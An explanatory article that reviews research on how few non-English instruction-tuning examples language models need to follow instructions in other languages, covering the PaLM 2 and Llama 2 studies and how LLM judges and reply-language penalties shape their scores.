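# How little multilingual instruction data is needed for cross-lingual instruction following

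## What instruction tuning is and how transfer to other languages is tested

Cross-lingual instruction following is a language model's ability to carry out requests in one language when its developers trained it to do so mostly or only in another, nearly always English. In instruction tuning, developers turn a model into an assistant by training it on examples of requests and good answers. Most of these examples are in English, but people use the models in dozens of languages. Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out how many non-English examples developers need to add for a model to work well in those languages. Published answers range from none, through a few dozen, to a translated copy of the whole training set in every language the developer can afford.

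### Pretraining, base models and instruction tuning

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers feed the model raw text, such as web pages and computer code, and adjust it to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is "How do you cook an omelette?", the model may continue with a recipe, or with more questions about eggs, because many web pages contain lists of similar questions.

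Instruction tuning is further training of a base model on pairs of instructions and good responses. For example, a pair might consist of the instruction "How do you cook an omelette?" and the response "Beat two eggs, pour them into hot butter and fold the omelette once it has set." In Finnish, the same pair would be "Miten munakas tehdään?" and "Vatkaa kaksi munaa, kaada ne kuumaan voihin ja taita munakas, kun se on hyytynyt." The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but from different text and much less of it. In *Got Compute, but No Data*, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) started from Poro 34B, a base model pretrained on a trillion tokens of English, Finnish and code, and tuned it on 4,692 English conversations plus varying amounts of Finnish. Many developers then add preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses,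 but most experiments with small multilingual mixtures stop before this stage.

Instruction data is biased towards English because writing good pairs by hand is slow and the question-and-answer sites that researchers mine for existing ones are mostly in English. Many larger datasets also consist of text that another company's model generated, under licences that restrict commercial use. Zosa and colleagues found little they could use in Finnish, so they turned to the usual remedy, machine translation, with Poro itself as the translator. Their pipeline skipped code blocks, which left English comments in the Finnish examples. This probably explains why the tuned model mixed the two languages when a prompt asked for output in a data format such as JSON.

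### Why English examples can work in Finnish

A base model may have learned a good deal of Finnish in pretraining, but it has not learned to follow instructions. If developers then tune it only in English, it is an open question whether it will also follow instructions in Finnish. It plausibly will if it processes the meaning of a sentence in much the same way regardless of language.

There is fair evidence that language models share some internal representations across languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages, including English, French and Chinese. The same internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) became active each time, and the model then converted the result into the language of the question. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues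 (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages and varied the English share from 20% to 90%. In their 12-layer models, the early and late layers were largely specific to one language and the middle layers were largely common to all. This held at every English share and in a model trained without English. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) calls such language-independent representations a recurring finding.

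This sharing is limited, though, and depends on pretraining. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports almost no overlap between English and Mandarin concepts in GPT-2, an old and predominantly English model, but more overlap in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares English-only models with models that also learned a second language, and reports that the second language shifts where English concepts lie relative to one another.

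Zosa and colleagues made a Finnish translation of IFEval, a test whose prompts include requirements that a program can check, such as using a given keyword. After tuning on English alone, Poro met 31% of the requirements in Finnish, against 36% in English, but only 47% of its replies to the Finnish prompts were in Finnish. Adding about 400 Finnish pairs raised that share to 90%, while accuracy barely changed, at 33%. With twice as many Finnish pairs, accuracy was 29%, so differences of a point or two mean little here. A model can evidently follow an instruction without answering in the right language, and in this case the Finnish examples mainly taught Poro to answer in Finnish. Poro is a favourable case, since Finnish made up about an eighth of its pretraining text.

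### The languages of a model and the languages of a test

An English-centric model is one whose pretraining text is overwhelmingly English. The standard example is Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) list 89.7% of its pretraining documents as English, 0.17% as German and 0.03% as Finnish. Another 8.4% had no identifiable language, partly because they were code. Llama 2 was pretrained on two trillion tokens, so 0.03% is still something like 600 million tokens of Finnish, far more than any instruction-tuning set contains.

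A low-resource language is one with little text in a given model's pretraining data, so the label can change from one model to the next. Kew and colleagues class Hindi as low-resource for Llama 2, despite its many speakers.

A tuning language is a language that appears in the instruction-tuning data. A held-out language is one that researchers test but leave out of that data. Papers often call held-out languages "unseen" or "zero-shot", which can mislead readers because the model may still have seen them in pretraining. In the main experiments of *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (Shaham, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), every test language was among the 50 most frequent in the base model's pretraining data. When such a model improves in Czech after tuning on Arabic and Russian, it has become better at using the Czech it learned in pretraining.

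Transfer to a language wholly absent from pretraining would be a much stronger claim and hard to establish. Shaham and colleagues cite Niklas Muennighoff and others (2023), who found some transfer to languages the model had never "intentionally" seen. The model may still have seen those languages by accident, since almost any large collection of web pages contains stray text in other languages.

### Substitution and augmentation

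Suppose a developer has 1,000 English pairs and wants to know whether 100 Finnish ones would help. The developer could test this in two ways.

| Training set | English pairs | Finnish pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Substitution | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Augmentation | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |

A substitution design replaces some English examples with non-English ones and keeps the total fixed. It suits a developer who can pay for 1,000 pairs and must decide whether some should be in Finnish. Shaham and colleagues, who worked with Google's multilingual PaLM 2, and Kew and colleagues, who worked mainly with Llama 2, both used this design. However, if English performance drops when 100 Finnish pairs replace English ones, the cause is unclear. The languages may be competing for capacity in the model, or the drop may come from training on 100 fewer English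 pairs. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the earlier studies.

An augmentation design keeps all the English examples and adds examples in other languages, so the total grows. This matches the situation of a developer who already has an English dataset and is deciding whether to extend it. The amount of English supervision stays constant, but a gain in Finnish, or in a held-out language such as Estonian, could come from the added languages or simply from having more data.

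Parallel data, meaning the same examples translated into several languages, removes part of that ambiguity. Dhaliwal and colleagues used the same 10,000 maths problems in every language, so their English-only set had 10,000 examples, a two-language set 20,000 and a ten-language set 100,000. The amount of training still grows with the number of languages. At 512 examples per update, one pass through the English set takes about 20 updates and one pass through the ten-language set about 195. They let every run continue for up to six passes and kept the version that scored best on validation problems, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it. They leave a comparison at a fixed token budget to future work.

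### How researchers score the responses

Open-ended responses have no answer key, so most studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares responses. Shaham and colleagues had their judge compare two responses to the same instruction, one from the model under test and one from a model tuned entirely in the language of the test, and then repeat the comparison in reverse order. A response that wins both times earns 1 point, a split verdict 0.5 and a double loss 0, so an average of 50% means the judge rated the two models equally. Kew and colleagues instead had their judge grade each response's helpfulness from 1 to 6. LLM judges make mistakes, particularly outside English, and sometimes fail to penalize a reply in the wrong language. Kew and colleagues therefore ran a language-identification program over the responses and gave the lowest grade to any in the wrong language.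 Such programs also measure reply-language agreement, the share of responses written in the language of the prompt. Tasks with one right answer need no judge. For maths, Dhaliwal and colleagues extract the final number from each solution and compare it with the correct one, and multiple-choice tests are scored in much the same way. These exact-match scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they don't measure how well a model writes in the language.

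### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

An experiment with English data prompted the multilingual question. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts and a uniform style of response.

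Human raters then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged its response equal to or better than that of GPT-4, then the strongest model available, in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single-turn, and it often lost track of earlier turns in longer conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations to the training data, the share of its responses rated excellent rose from 45% to 76%. The test used only ten conversations, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large an increase.

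They took these results as support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment (here, instruction tuning and related training) "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users." For example, a base model can continue a question with a forum argument, a list of further questions or a helpful answer. Under this hypothesis, tuning mostly makes the model select the helpful answer.

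Three years on, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes this as a dominant perspective. It also has critics, who reason that if the capability were already there, performance should level off after very little tuning, and who show that on many tasks it does not. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the dispute to loose terms and propose a measure:

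$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

θ stands for the model's weights, T for a task and δ for a target score. C is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it can use those weights. The hypothesis is then that C is small for many tasks that would need a very long program without them. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to get the best performance from models that had only been pretrained. They needed far less after post-training (instruction tuning and the stages that follow it). Pretraining supplies the ability, but the word "superficial" understates how much easier post-training makes it to reach.

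If tuning mostly selects a format, as the hypothesis holds, then a base model that already learned a language such as Finnish in pretraining should need only a few instruction examples in that language. Researchers have since taken three positions. Shaham and colleagues and Kew and colleagues hold that a small share of non-English examples is enough, at least for languages reasonably well represented in pretraining. Nadezhda Chirkova and Vassilina Nikoulina (2024) represent the view that English alone can be enough. Dhaliwal and colleagues argue that wide language coverage continues to help, especially for low-resource languages.

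## Forty non-English examples in a multilingual model

The best evidence that a few dozen non-English examples are enough comes from experiments that Shaham and colleagues, at Tel Aviv University and Google Research, first published in January 2024. They replaced 40 of 4,640 English training examples with examples in 11 other languages, and the resulting model followed instructions substantially better in those languages. In a second version of the experiment, the model also improved in languages that were not among the examples. Translating the full set into all 11 languages would produce 51,040 examples, so the finding suggested that developers could skip nearly all of that work.

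They used PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023 and has since replaced with its Gemini models. Google pretrained it on hundreds of languages, and Shaham and colleagues think this breadth may be a key to the transfer they found. Their results are therefore best read as a finding about models already pretrained on many languages.

### The training and test data

Of the 4,640 training examples, 1,000 came from LIMA, the small English set described above, and 3,640 from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. Shaham and colleagues kept only the first prompt and response of each OpenAssistant conversation. The prompts resemble what people ask a chatbot, such as how to keep a dog hydrated or what Fermat's Last Theorem means.

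They used Google Translate to translate the whole set into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. With English, that makes 12 languages from five families, in six scripts.

Each language mixture contained all 4,640 examples, each once and in only one language. The mixtures therefore had the same content and size and differed only in language. This is a strength of the design, because a better score cannot come from more or better examples.

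For the test, they also translated 617 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of English prompts, leaving out those from OpenAssistant because they had trained on OpenAssistant data. They tuned PaLM 2-S and used an instruction-tuned version of the larger PaLM 2-L as the judge. They then compared its judgments with those of native speakers in four languages.

### What a score of 50 means

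Every score in the paper comes from the side-by-side contest described above. The model under test, $M_D$, learned from some training set $D$, and its opponent, $M_{D_L}$, from the full set of 4,640 examples in the test language $L$. With 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie (a split verdict) and 0 for a loss, the score is the average over the 617 instructions, as a percentage:

$$\mathrm{IT}_L(M_D) = S{\times}S(M_{D_L}, M_D) = 100 \cdot \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{617}$$

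$S{\times}S$ stands for the side-by-side comparison, $W$ for the number of wins and $T$ for the number of ties.

Suppose the English-only model is compared in Czech with the model tuned on all 4,640 examples in Czech. If the English-only model wins 180 comparisons, ties 190 and loses 247, it earns 180 + 95 = 275 points out of 617, a score of 44.6. A score of 50 would mean that the judge rated the two models equally good in Czech overall.

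Shaham and colleagues call this opponent a high bar, which it is for a model with few or no Czech examples, but several of their mixtures beat it, scoring above 50. Scores in different languages are hard to compare because the opponent changes. If PaLM 2 writes poor Swahili even after full tuning in Swahili, a score of 50 in that language means only that another model writes it about as poorly. With 617 instructions, the margin of error on a single score is up to about four points either way, so small gaps around 50 mean little.

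### Tuning in a single language

Shaham and colleagues first tuned 12 models, each on the full set in one language, and tested each model in all 12 languages. Every model could follow instructions to some degree outside its own tuning language. The model tuned on Hindi transferred least well, but it still scored above 30 in nine of the other 11 languages. The score is the percentage of comparisons a model wins, with a tie counting as half a win. In a manual check, 239 of 240 responses were in the language of the prompt.

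They then compared the 12 models with the untuned PaLM 2. Tuning in any one of the languages improved instruction following in all of them.

Training on English gave the highest average score across languages, and Italian and Spanish also did well. English may be a good language to transfer from, perhaps because PaLM 2 is strongest in it. But the English model also had the advantage of training on original text, while the other 11 were trained on machine translations, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

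Tuning on English alone thus gave this model some ability to follow instructions in other languages. The English-only model is also the starting point for the experiment with the 40 non-English examples.

### Replacing 1% of the English examples

In the second experiment, Shaham and colleagues divided P% of the examples evenly among all 12 languages and kept the rest in English. They tried P = 1 and every multiple of 10 from 10 to 100. The paper gives the figure of 40 for P = 1, and the other rows below are calculated from the size of the set and the even split.

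| P | English examples | Examples in each other language | Non-English examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,640 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,600 | 3 or 4 | 40 |
| 10 | about 4,210 | about 39 | about 430 |
| 50 | about 2,510 | about 190 | about 2,130 |
| 100 | about 390 | about 390 | about 4,250 |

Non-English examples raised the scores in their own languages, as expected, but surprisingly few were needed. Shaham and colleagues report that the significant improvement came with the first step, from no non-English examples to 40. They present this as extending the LIMA result from variety in tasks to variety in language.

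The English score, by contrast, fell as the share of English examples shrank. The paper's discussion gives no figure for the loss. At P = 100 the model had about 390 English examples instead of 4,640, so the cause may simply be less English data, which is the objection that Dhaliwal and colleagues raise against substitution designs. At P = 1, English keeps 99% of its examples and the other languages already get much of the benefit, which makes the small mixture attractive to a developer with a fixed budget.

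The model tuned on the P = 100 mixture, which gives all 12 languages equal shares, matched or beat the single-language model in eight of them. It did so with a twelfth as many examples in each language, such as about 390 in Czech against 4,640. Tuning in many languages at once can evidently substitute for a good deal of data in any one of them. However, the single-language models outside English were tuned only on machine translations, while the mixture included about 390 examples of original English. Some of the mixture's success may come from that cleaner text. English, where the single-language model was tuned only on original text, was presumably among the four languages in which the mixture did worse.

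The 40 examples are the total for all 11 languages, though people often misreport 40 as the number for each. That works out to three or four per language, few enough for one native speaker to write in a day. The training set also included 4,600 English examples.

Later papers have also attached the 40-example figure to the wrong result. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), a study of how reasoning models drift between languages, attributes the 40 examples to Kew and colleagues and says they gave quality on a par with single-language tuning. It attributes to Shaham and colleagues the conclusion that two or three languages are "necessary and sufficient", which comes from Kew and colleagues. The claim of parity is stronger than what Shaham and colleagues reported, which was that 40 examples brought a substantial improvement. Their count of eight languages at or above parity comes from the equal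 mixture, which had about a hundred times as many non-English examples.

### How often the model saw the 40 examples

Forty is the number of distinct examples, and the model trained on each of them many times. Shaham and colleagues tuned every model for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 128, which means that the model learned from 128 examples at each step. Over the whole run it therefore processed

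$$2{,}000 \times 128 = 256{,}000$$

examples, counting repeats. They also drew 250 examples from each training set as a development set, to monitor progress. If they removed these from the training data, 4,390 remained, and otherwise the full 4,640. Dividing 256,000 by these two numbers gives 58 and 55 passes through the data.

At that rate, the model processed non-English examples about 2,200 to 2,300 times in total, or around 200 times for each language. An average batch contained slightly more than one non-English example.

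These figures are upper limits, because the version of each model that was kept may have come from early in training, after fewer passes. Shaham and colleagues saved several versions during training and kept the one whose responses to the development examples shared the most wording with the reference responses, as measured by ROUGE-L. With 1% of the examples in other languages, a random sample of 250 would include only two or three of them, so this choice depended almost entirely on English.

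The 40 examples were cheap to obtain, but the model trained on them repeatedly. A developer who added the same 40 examples and stopped after six passes, the most that Dhaliwal and colleagues allowed in their experiments, would show the model a non-English example only 240 times. That might be enough, but Shaham and colleagues did not vary the length of training, so we can't tell from their results whether the repetition mattered.

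### Languages absent from the tuning data

The third experiment tested whether the 40 examples also help in languages other than those they are written in. If they don't, a developer still needs a few examples for every language that users might speak. Shaham and colleagues repeated the second experiment with six tuning languages (English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili) and held out the other six (Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi and Spanish). At P = 1, the even split gives seven or eight examples in each of the five non-English tuning languages.

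The average score rose quickly in those five languages, as before. The paper's most important result is that it also rose quickly in the six held-out languages, again from P = 1. Fewer than 40 examples in Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili can hardly have taught PaLM 2 any Hebrew or Chinese, so the improvement there must draw on what the model learned in pretraining, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

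Every held-out language except Chinese was related to a language in the tuning data. Estonian is closely related to Finnish, and Spanish to Italian. Hebrew belongs to the same family as Arabic, and Czech and Hindi to the same family as Russian. These relationships could have made transfer easier, although Shaham and colleagues found no clear effect of similarity when they looked for one among Slavic languages.

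### From one tuning language to six

The mixtures so far had six or 12 languages, so they don't show how many a developer needs. In the fourth experiment, Shaham and colleagues started with one tuning language and added the others one at a time, always dividing the same total number of examples equally among them. They did this in three orders and tested every model in the six held-out languages.

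| Number of tuning languages | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finnish | Swahili | Italian |
| 2 | + English | + Italian | + Finnish |
| 3 | + Russian | + Arabic | + English |
| 4 | + Italian | + English | + Arabic |
| 5 | + Swahili | + Finnish | + Russian |
| 6 | + Arabic | + Russian | + Swahili |

The average held-out score rose as the number of training languages increased from one to four, reaching nearly 50. This means that a model with no Czech or Hindi examples did nearly as well in those languages, on average, as models trained on each one alone. Adding a fifth and sixth language did not improve the score further.

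Some of the rise in the average score could come from adding English in particular. None of the orders starts with English, which was the best single language to transfer from in the first experiment. English enters the first order at two languages, the third at three and the second at four. The share of models with English in their tuning data therefore rises from none to all between one and four languages and then stays constant, and the average score follows the same pattern. The starting point is also lower than it would be for most developers, who begin with English data.

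Another test suggests that English is not the whole explanation. Shaham and colleagues randomly divided the 12 languages into six pairs and tuned a model on each pair, with half of the examples in each language. They compared each of these models with the two tuned on either language alone, testing all three in the remaining ten languages. The two-language model had the best average for every pair, including the five without English. In the sixth pair, English and Spanish, replacing half of the English examples with Spanish ones improved on English alone.

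The benefit of a second language therefore seems well supported, at least for PaLM 2. The evidence that gains level off at four languages is weaker, since it comes from three orders drawn from the same six languages. It also doesn't show whether each language would benefit from more examples, because the total stayed fixed, so each language had about 1,160 examples in the four-language models and about 770 in the six-language ones.

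### One model, translated text and 12 languages

One of the three limitations Shaham and colleagues list is that they tested only PaLM 2, and they warn that results may vary with other models. Kew and colleagues were studying much the same question at the time with English-centric models, which had less non-English ability for the examples to build on.

They also machine-translated all their non-English data. This gave them identical content in every language, which they needed for a controlled comparison, but it introduced errors. It also meant that the test questions were ones English speakers had asked. A model that answers these well in Swahili may do worse on the questions Swahili speakers want answered.

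The last limitation they name is the number of languages. Twelve is a small share of the hundreds in PaLM 2's pretraining data, and they chose all 12 from a list of the 50 most frequent. *XIFBench* (2025), a later test of instruction following in six languages, classes two of the 12, Hindi and Swahili, as low-resource, using a general classification of the world's languages. But PaLM 2's pretraining data contained more text in each of them than in most of its other languages. The experiments did not test whether 40 examples would have any effect for the least frequent languages in that data.

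The tasks were also narrow. All the training examples were single exchanges, and the only measure of success was which of two open-ended responses a judge preferred. Dhaliwal and colleagues have since tested multilingual tuning on maths problems and on API calling, in which the model must write the exact command that makes another program act. A small mistake usually makes such a command fail, while a judge may still like a fluent response that contains one.

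## Two or three tuning languages in an English-centric model

Most open models of the time were trained on much less non-English text than PaLM 2. Kew and colleagues concluded that tuning such English-centric models on two to three languages is "both necessary and sufficient" for effective transfer to other languages. That count includes English, so a developer would add only one or two. They released the paper in December 2023 and a revised version in November 2024.

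They give good evidence that tuning on one or two extra languages greatly improves conversation in languages that were reasonably frequent in pretraining. The evidence that the extra languages are necessary is weaker, and they are sufficient only for some languages and tasks. Most of the experiments used Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that newer models have long since overtaken, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

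### Six mixtures of 3,200 conversations

Kew and colleagues started with 3,200 English conversations from OpenAssistant, the volunteer-written collection that Shaham and colleagues also used. They replaced 200 of these with Spanish conversations, then another 200 with Russian ones, and did the same for German, Chinese and French in turn. This gave them six mixtures, including the English-only one, each with 3,200 conversations.

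| Mixture | English | Spanish | Russian | German | Chinese | French | Non-English share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mono | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-2 | 3,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.25% |
| Multi-3 | 2,800 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Multi-4 | 2,600 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 18.75% |
| Multi-5 | 2,400 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 25% |
| Multi-6 | 2,200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 31.25% |

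The smallest addition was 200 Spanish conversations, five times the 40 non-English examples in Shaham and colleagues' 1% mixture, so the experiments can't show whether 40 would have been enough for Llama 2.

A few dozen stray Spanish conversations in the English-only set could have spoiled the comparison. To reduce that risk, Kew and colleagues kept only conversations whose language a program had identified with at least 0.8 confidence.

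German, for example, is held out of the first three mixtures and included in the other three, so comparing them shows whether 200 German conversations improve performance in German beyond the gains from the Spanish and Russian ones. Once scores had levelled off, adding the test language brought no significant gain in most cases.

### Results on five tasks

How much extra tuning languages helped depended heavily on how open-ended the task was. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B in languages with a fair amount of pretraining text.

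| Task | What the model has to produce | Effect of adding tuning languages |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn dialogue | A free response to a request | Large gains |
| Sentence simplification | A plainer version of a sentence | Large gains if the instruction is in the language of the sentence |
| Extractive question answering | A few words from a given passage | Marginal gains |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | A letter from A to E | No consistent gains |
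| Natural language inference | Nothing; researchers compare the probabilities of fixed answers | No gains |

In dialogue, scores improved most when Spanish, the first additional language, was added. They generally levelled off at three languages, when Russian was added. The main experiments always added languages in the same order, so these results alone can't separate the effect of a third language from that of Russian in particular, which was also the first language in a non-Latin script.

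English performance held steady on all five tasks, even when other languages replaced 1,000 of the 3,200 English conversations. Dhaliwal and colleagues cite both this study and the PaLM 2 study by Shaham and colleagues as evidence that larger substitutions degrade English. The PaLM 2 results fit that claim better. Kew and colleagues kept at least 2,200 English conversations, whereas the most evenly mixed PaLM 2 training set contained only about 390 English examples.

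### How the penalty for the wrong language shapes the dialogue scores

On the LLM judge's helpfulness scale of 1 to 6, any dialogue response in the wrong language received a 1. A correct English answer to a German question therefore got the same score as nonsense. This is defensible, since most people who write in German want a German answer, but the scores combine the ability to answer helpfully with the ability to answer in the right language.

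Let $a$ be the reply-language agreement and $h$ the average grade of the responses in the right language. All the others get a 1, so the average score is

$$\bar{s} = a\,h + (1-a)\cdot 1 = 1 + a\,(h-1).$$

Poro was not part of this study, but its rise in reply-language agreement from 47% to 90% illustrates the effect. If its Finnish responses had an average grade of 4 both times, its score under this rule would rise from 2.41 to 3.70. That would look like a large improvement in helpfulness, even though the Finnish responses had not improved.

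Some of Llama 2's large dialogue gains therefore come from answering in the right language. Kew and colleagues likewise suggest that a little multilingual data teaches the model a simple mapping from prompt language to response language.

The formula also helps to interpret the plateau. Once a model almost always replies in the right language, $a$ has little room to rise, and the score can only improve if the responses get better. Since the scores stayed roughly flat from three languages to six, the extra languages probably didn't improve the responses much, at least not in ways the judge could detect. Kew and colleagues did not measure how well the judge agreed with human raters on their models' responses. They did read random samples in English, Spanish and German, and their ranking of the languages matched the judge's, with English best and German last.

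### Simplification and question answering

For sentence simplification, Kew and colleagues tried writing the instruction in the test language and in English. The sentence to simplify was always in the test language, so in the second case the model had to answer an English instruction in, say, German.

With the first kind of prompt, the results looked much like those for dialogue. The second tuning language brought the biggest gain, and scores generally levelled off at three. With English instructions, scores were far lower. They tended to rise with more tuning languages but never reached those for the first kind of prompt. A model that has learned to answer in the language of the request will probably answer an English instruction in English, which is the wrong language here. Translating the instruction would have helped users of such a model more than any of the extra tuning languages.

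The question-answering test, XQuAD, has 1,190 questions that professionals translated into several languages. Each comes with a passage that contains the answer. Chat-tuned models tend to answer in long sentences, which makes automatic scoring difficult. Kew and colleagues therefore started each response for the model with a phrase like "Based on the passage, the answer to the question is", and checked whether the correct answer came next. In German and Russian the models kept repeating the question first, so the researchers removed the repetition before scoring.

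Scores in German and Chinese rose slightly with a second tuning language and soon levelled off. Scores in Hindi and Greek stayed low with every mixture. The small gains are not very surprising, because a model that copies its answer from a German passage will produce German words anyway. There was therefore less for the extra tuning languages to correct than in dialogue.

### Tests with fixed answers

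The multiple-choice test, X-CSQA, has 1,000 commonsense questions with five options each. The model answers with a single letter, so it can't reply in the wrong language. Extra tuning languages brought no consistent gain. With 1,000 questions, though, the margin of error on a score is up to about three points either way, so a gain of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

In XNLI, a test of natural language inference, the model must decide whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kew and colleagues inserted each possible answer into a template and took the version to which the model gave the highest probability, rather than having the model write an answer. This let them test the untuned base model in the same way, and they found no measurable gain from instruction tuning with any mixture, including the English-only one. The XNLI results therefore provide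 little evidence about how many tuning languages a model needs.

Later results on other models are similar. Soykan and Şahin (2024), in *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, tuned three families of multilingual base models on 67,000 examples, using different sets of 14 languages as well as a set of 52. On XNLI, where chance is 33.3%, the untuned BLOOM-7B scored 41.1%, and the tuned versions averaged between 40.9% and 41.6%, depending on the set of languages. mGPT's score also barely changed. Only mT5-xl improved clearly, from chance to between 36% and 37%.

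However, Dhaliwal and colleagues found that a second tuning language improved scores in maths, where answers are also fixed. They had tuned their models on maths problems, whereas Kew and colleagues tuned on conversations and then tested on multiple-choice questions. Adding Spanish conversations may do little for multiple-choice reasoning because conversations in any language do little for it. If so, multilingual examples of the task itself might still help.

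### Resource tiers and larger models

Kew and colleagues grouped the test languages by how much of each was in the model's pretraining data. Performance on dialogue and simplification improved substantially in medium-resource languages and in high-resource ones such as German. In low-resource languages such as Hindi and Greek, performance improved little on any task. The researchers call pretraining exposure the limiting factor.

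Under the scoring formula, this could happen even if tuning improved reply-language agreement equally in every language, because replying in Hindi more often adds little to the score if the model's Hindi is poor. With the same rise from 47% to 90%, a language in which the model's responses average a grade of 4 gains about 1.3 points, while one in which they average 2 gains only about 0.4.

Llama 2 70B did much better in dialogue than the 7B model, matching its own English performance in many high- and medium-resource languages. Its performance in low-resource languages was considerably better than the 7B model's but still poor. When tuned only on English, the 70B model still transferred badly, so it also needed a second tuning language. Its gains tended to level off at two tuning languages, while the 7B model typically needed three.

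This is the source of the phrase "two to three". The difference fits the idea that the larger model already had most of the ability it needed. Its better German helped little while it answered in English, and Spanish examples were enough to get it to answer in German.

Kew and colleagues also repeated the tests on Falcon 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They report that two to three languages were enough in all four models. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to Llama 2 7B, though three of the four models come from Meta. All four are English-centric, so the tests don't show how many languages a model with more balanced pretraining would need.

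### More languages or more examples

In the main experiments, each new language also added 200 non-English conversations. Going from one tuning language to three therefore also raised the number of non-English conversations from zero to 400, and either change could have caused the improvement.

Kew and colleagues tested this in two further experiments on the dialogue task. In the first, they kept the total number of non-English examples at 400 and spread them over more and more languages. In the second, they kept the languages fixed and increased the number of examples in them. Adding languages had a stronger effect than adding examples.

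The second experiment is hard to interpret because the paper's text and the figure caption give different numbers for how many languages were fixed. Scores in the main experiments levelled off at three languages. If the fixed set had three, including English, there was little left to gain, so extra examples would not be expected to help. If it had only two, the same result would be much stronger evidence that adding a language helps more than adding examples in a language already included. The first experiment does not have this problem and supports the conclusion better.

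The main experiments had a second possible confound. Volunteers had written the non-English conversations from scratch, so each added language also brought new topics and requests. In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues had stressed the value of varied prompts, and the extra variety might have produced the gains. To test this, Kew and colleagues replaced the volunteers' conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo translations of conversations from the English set. This kept the content the same across mixtures, as in the PaLM 2 experiments.

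The dialogue scores did not differ significantly between the two versions. New content therefore doesn't explain the gains, and a developer without native conversations could evidently use translated ones. Kew and colleagues add that the originals may not have been very diverse, because volunteers followed the same guidelines in every language. Similar helpfulness grades also don't mean that the models wrote equally natural German, since a judge may well give full marks to a response that a native speaker would find stilted.

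### Were two languages necessary?

The claim that two to three tuning languages are both necessary and sufficient makes more sense as two claims, that a model needs at least two and that three are enough. Three cannot be necessary, because two were enough for the 70B model.

Adding Spanish to the English tuning data sharply raised dialogue scores, which supports tuning on at least one language besides English. The rise appeared in small and large models, and the translation experiment showed that it did not depend on new content. Under these training settings, English-centric models tuned only on English were clearly much worse at conversation in other languages.

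English-only tuning may still work. *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?* (2024) notes that Nadezhda Chirkova and Vassilina Nikoulina obtained responses in four other languages after tuning on English alone with a carefully chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model). A second language may be an easy way to get a model to answer in the language of the prompt, but not the only way.

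Whether a second tuning language is needed also depends on the base model. PaLM 2 almost always answered in the language of the prompt after tuning on a single language. A second tuning language can improve such a model's responses, but the model doesn't need it to respond in the right language.

Dhaliwal and colleagues found similar results in the more recent Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, where they compared tuning on English alone with tuning on English plus one other language. In test languages that were in neither training set, the two-language models were more accurate in 74% of comparisons, with a median gain of 1.6 points in maths and 3.4 in API calling. However, the two-language models also had twice as many training examples.

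"Useful" would have been a safer word than "necessary", and for conversation in Llama 2 "very useful".

### Were three languages sufficient?

The evidence for "sufficient" is that adding languages after the third brought no significant gain in most cases, even in the languages added. This was useful to a developer of a Llama 2 chat assistant who cared mainly about German, French or Chinese, because two hundred conversations each in Spanish and Russian did about as much for those three languages as a wider mixture.

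The plateau shows only that adding more tuning languages stopped helping. When Llama 2 7B's scores levelled off, it was still less helpful in most other languages than in English. Unlike the PaLM 2 experiments, the main experiments included no model tuned entirely in the test language, and they never used more than 200 conversations in any language other than English. We therefore can't tell from them whether 3,200 German conversations would have produced a better German assistant.

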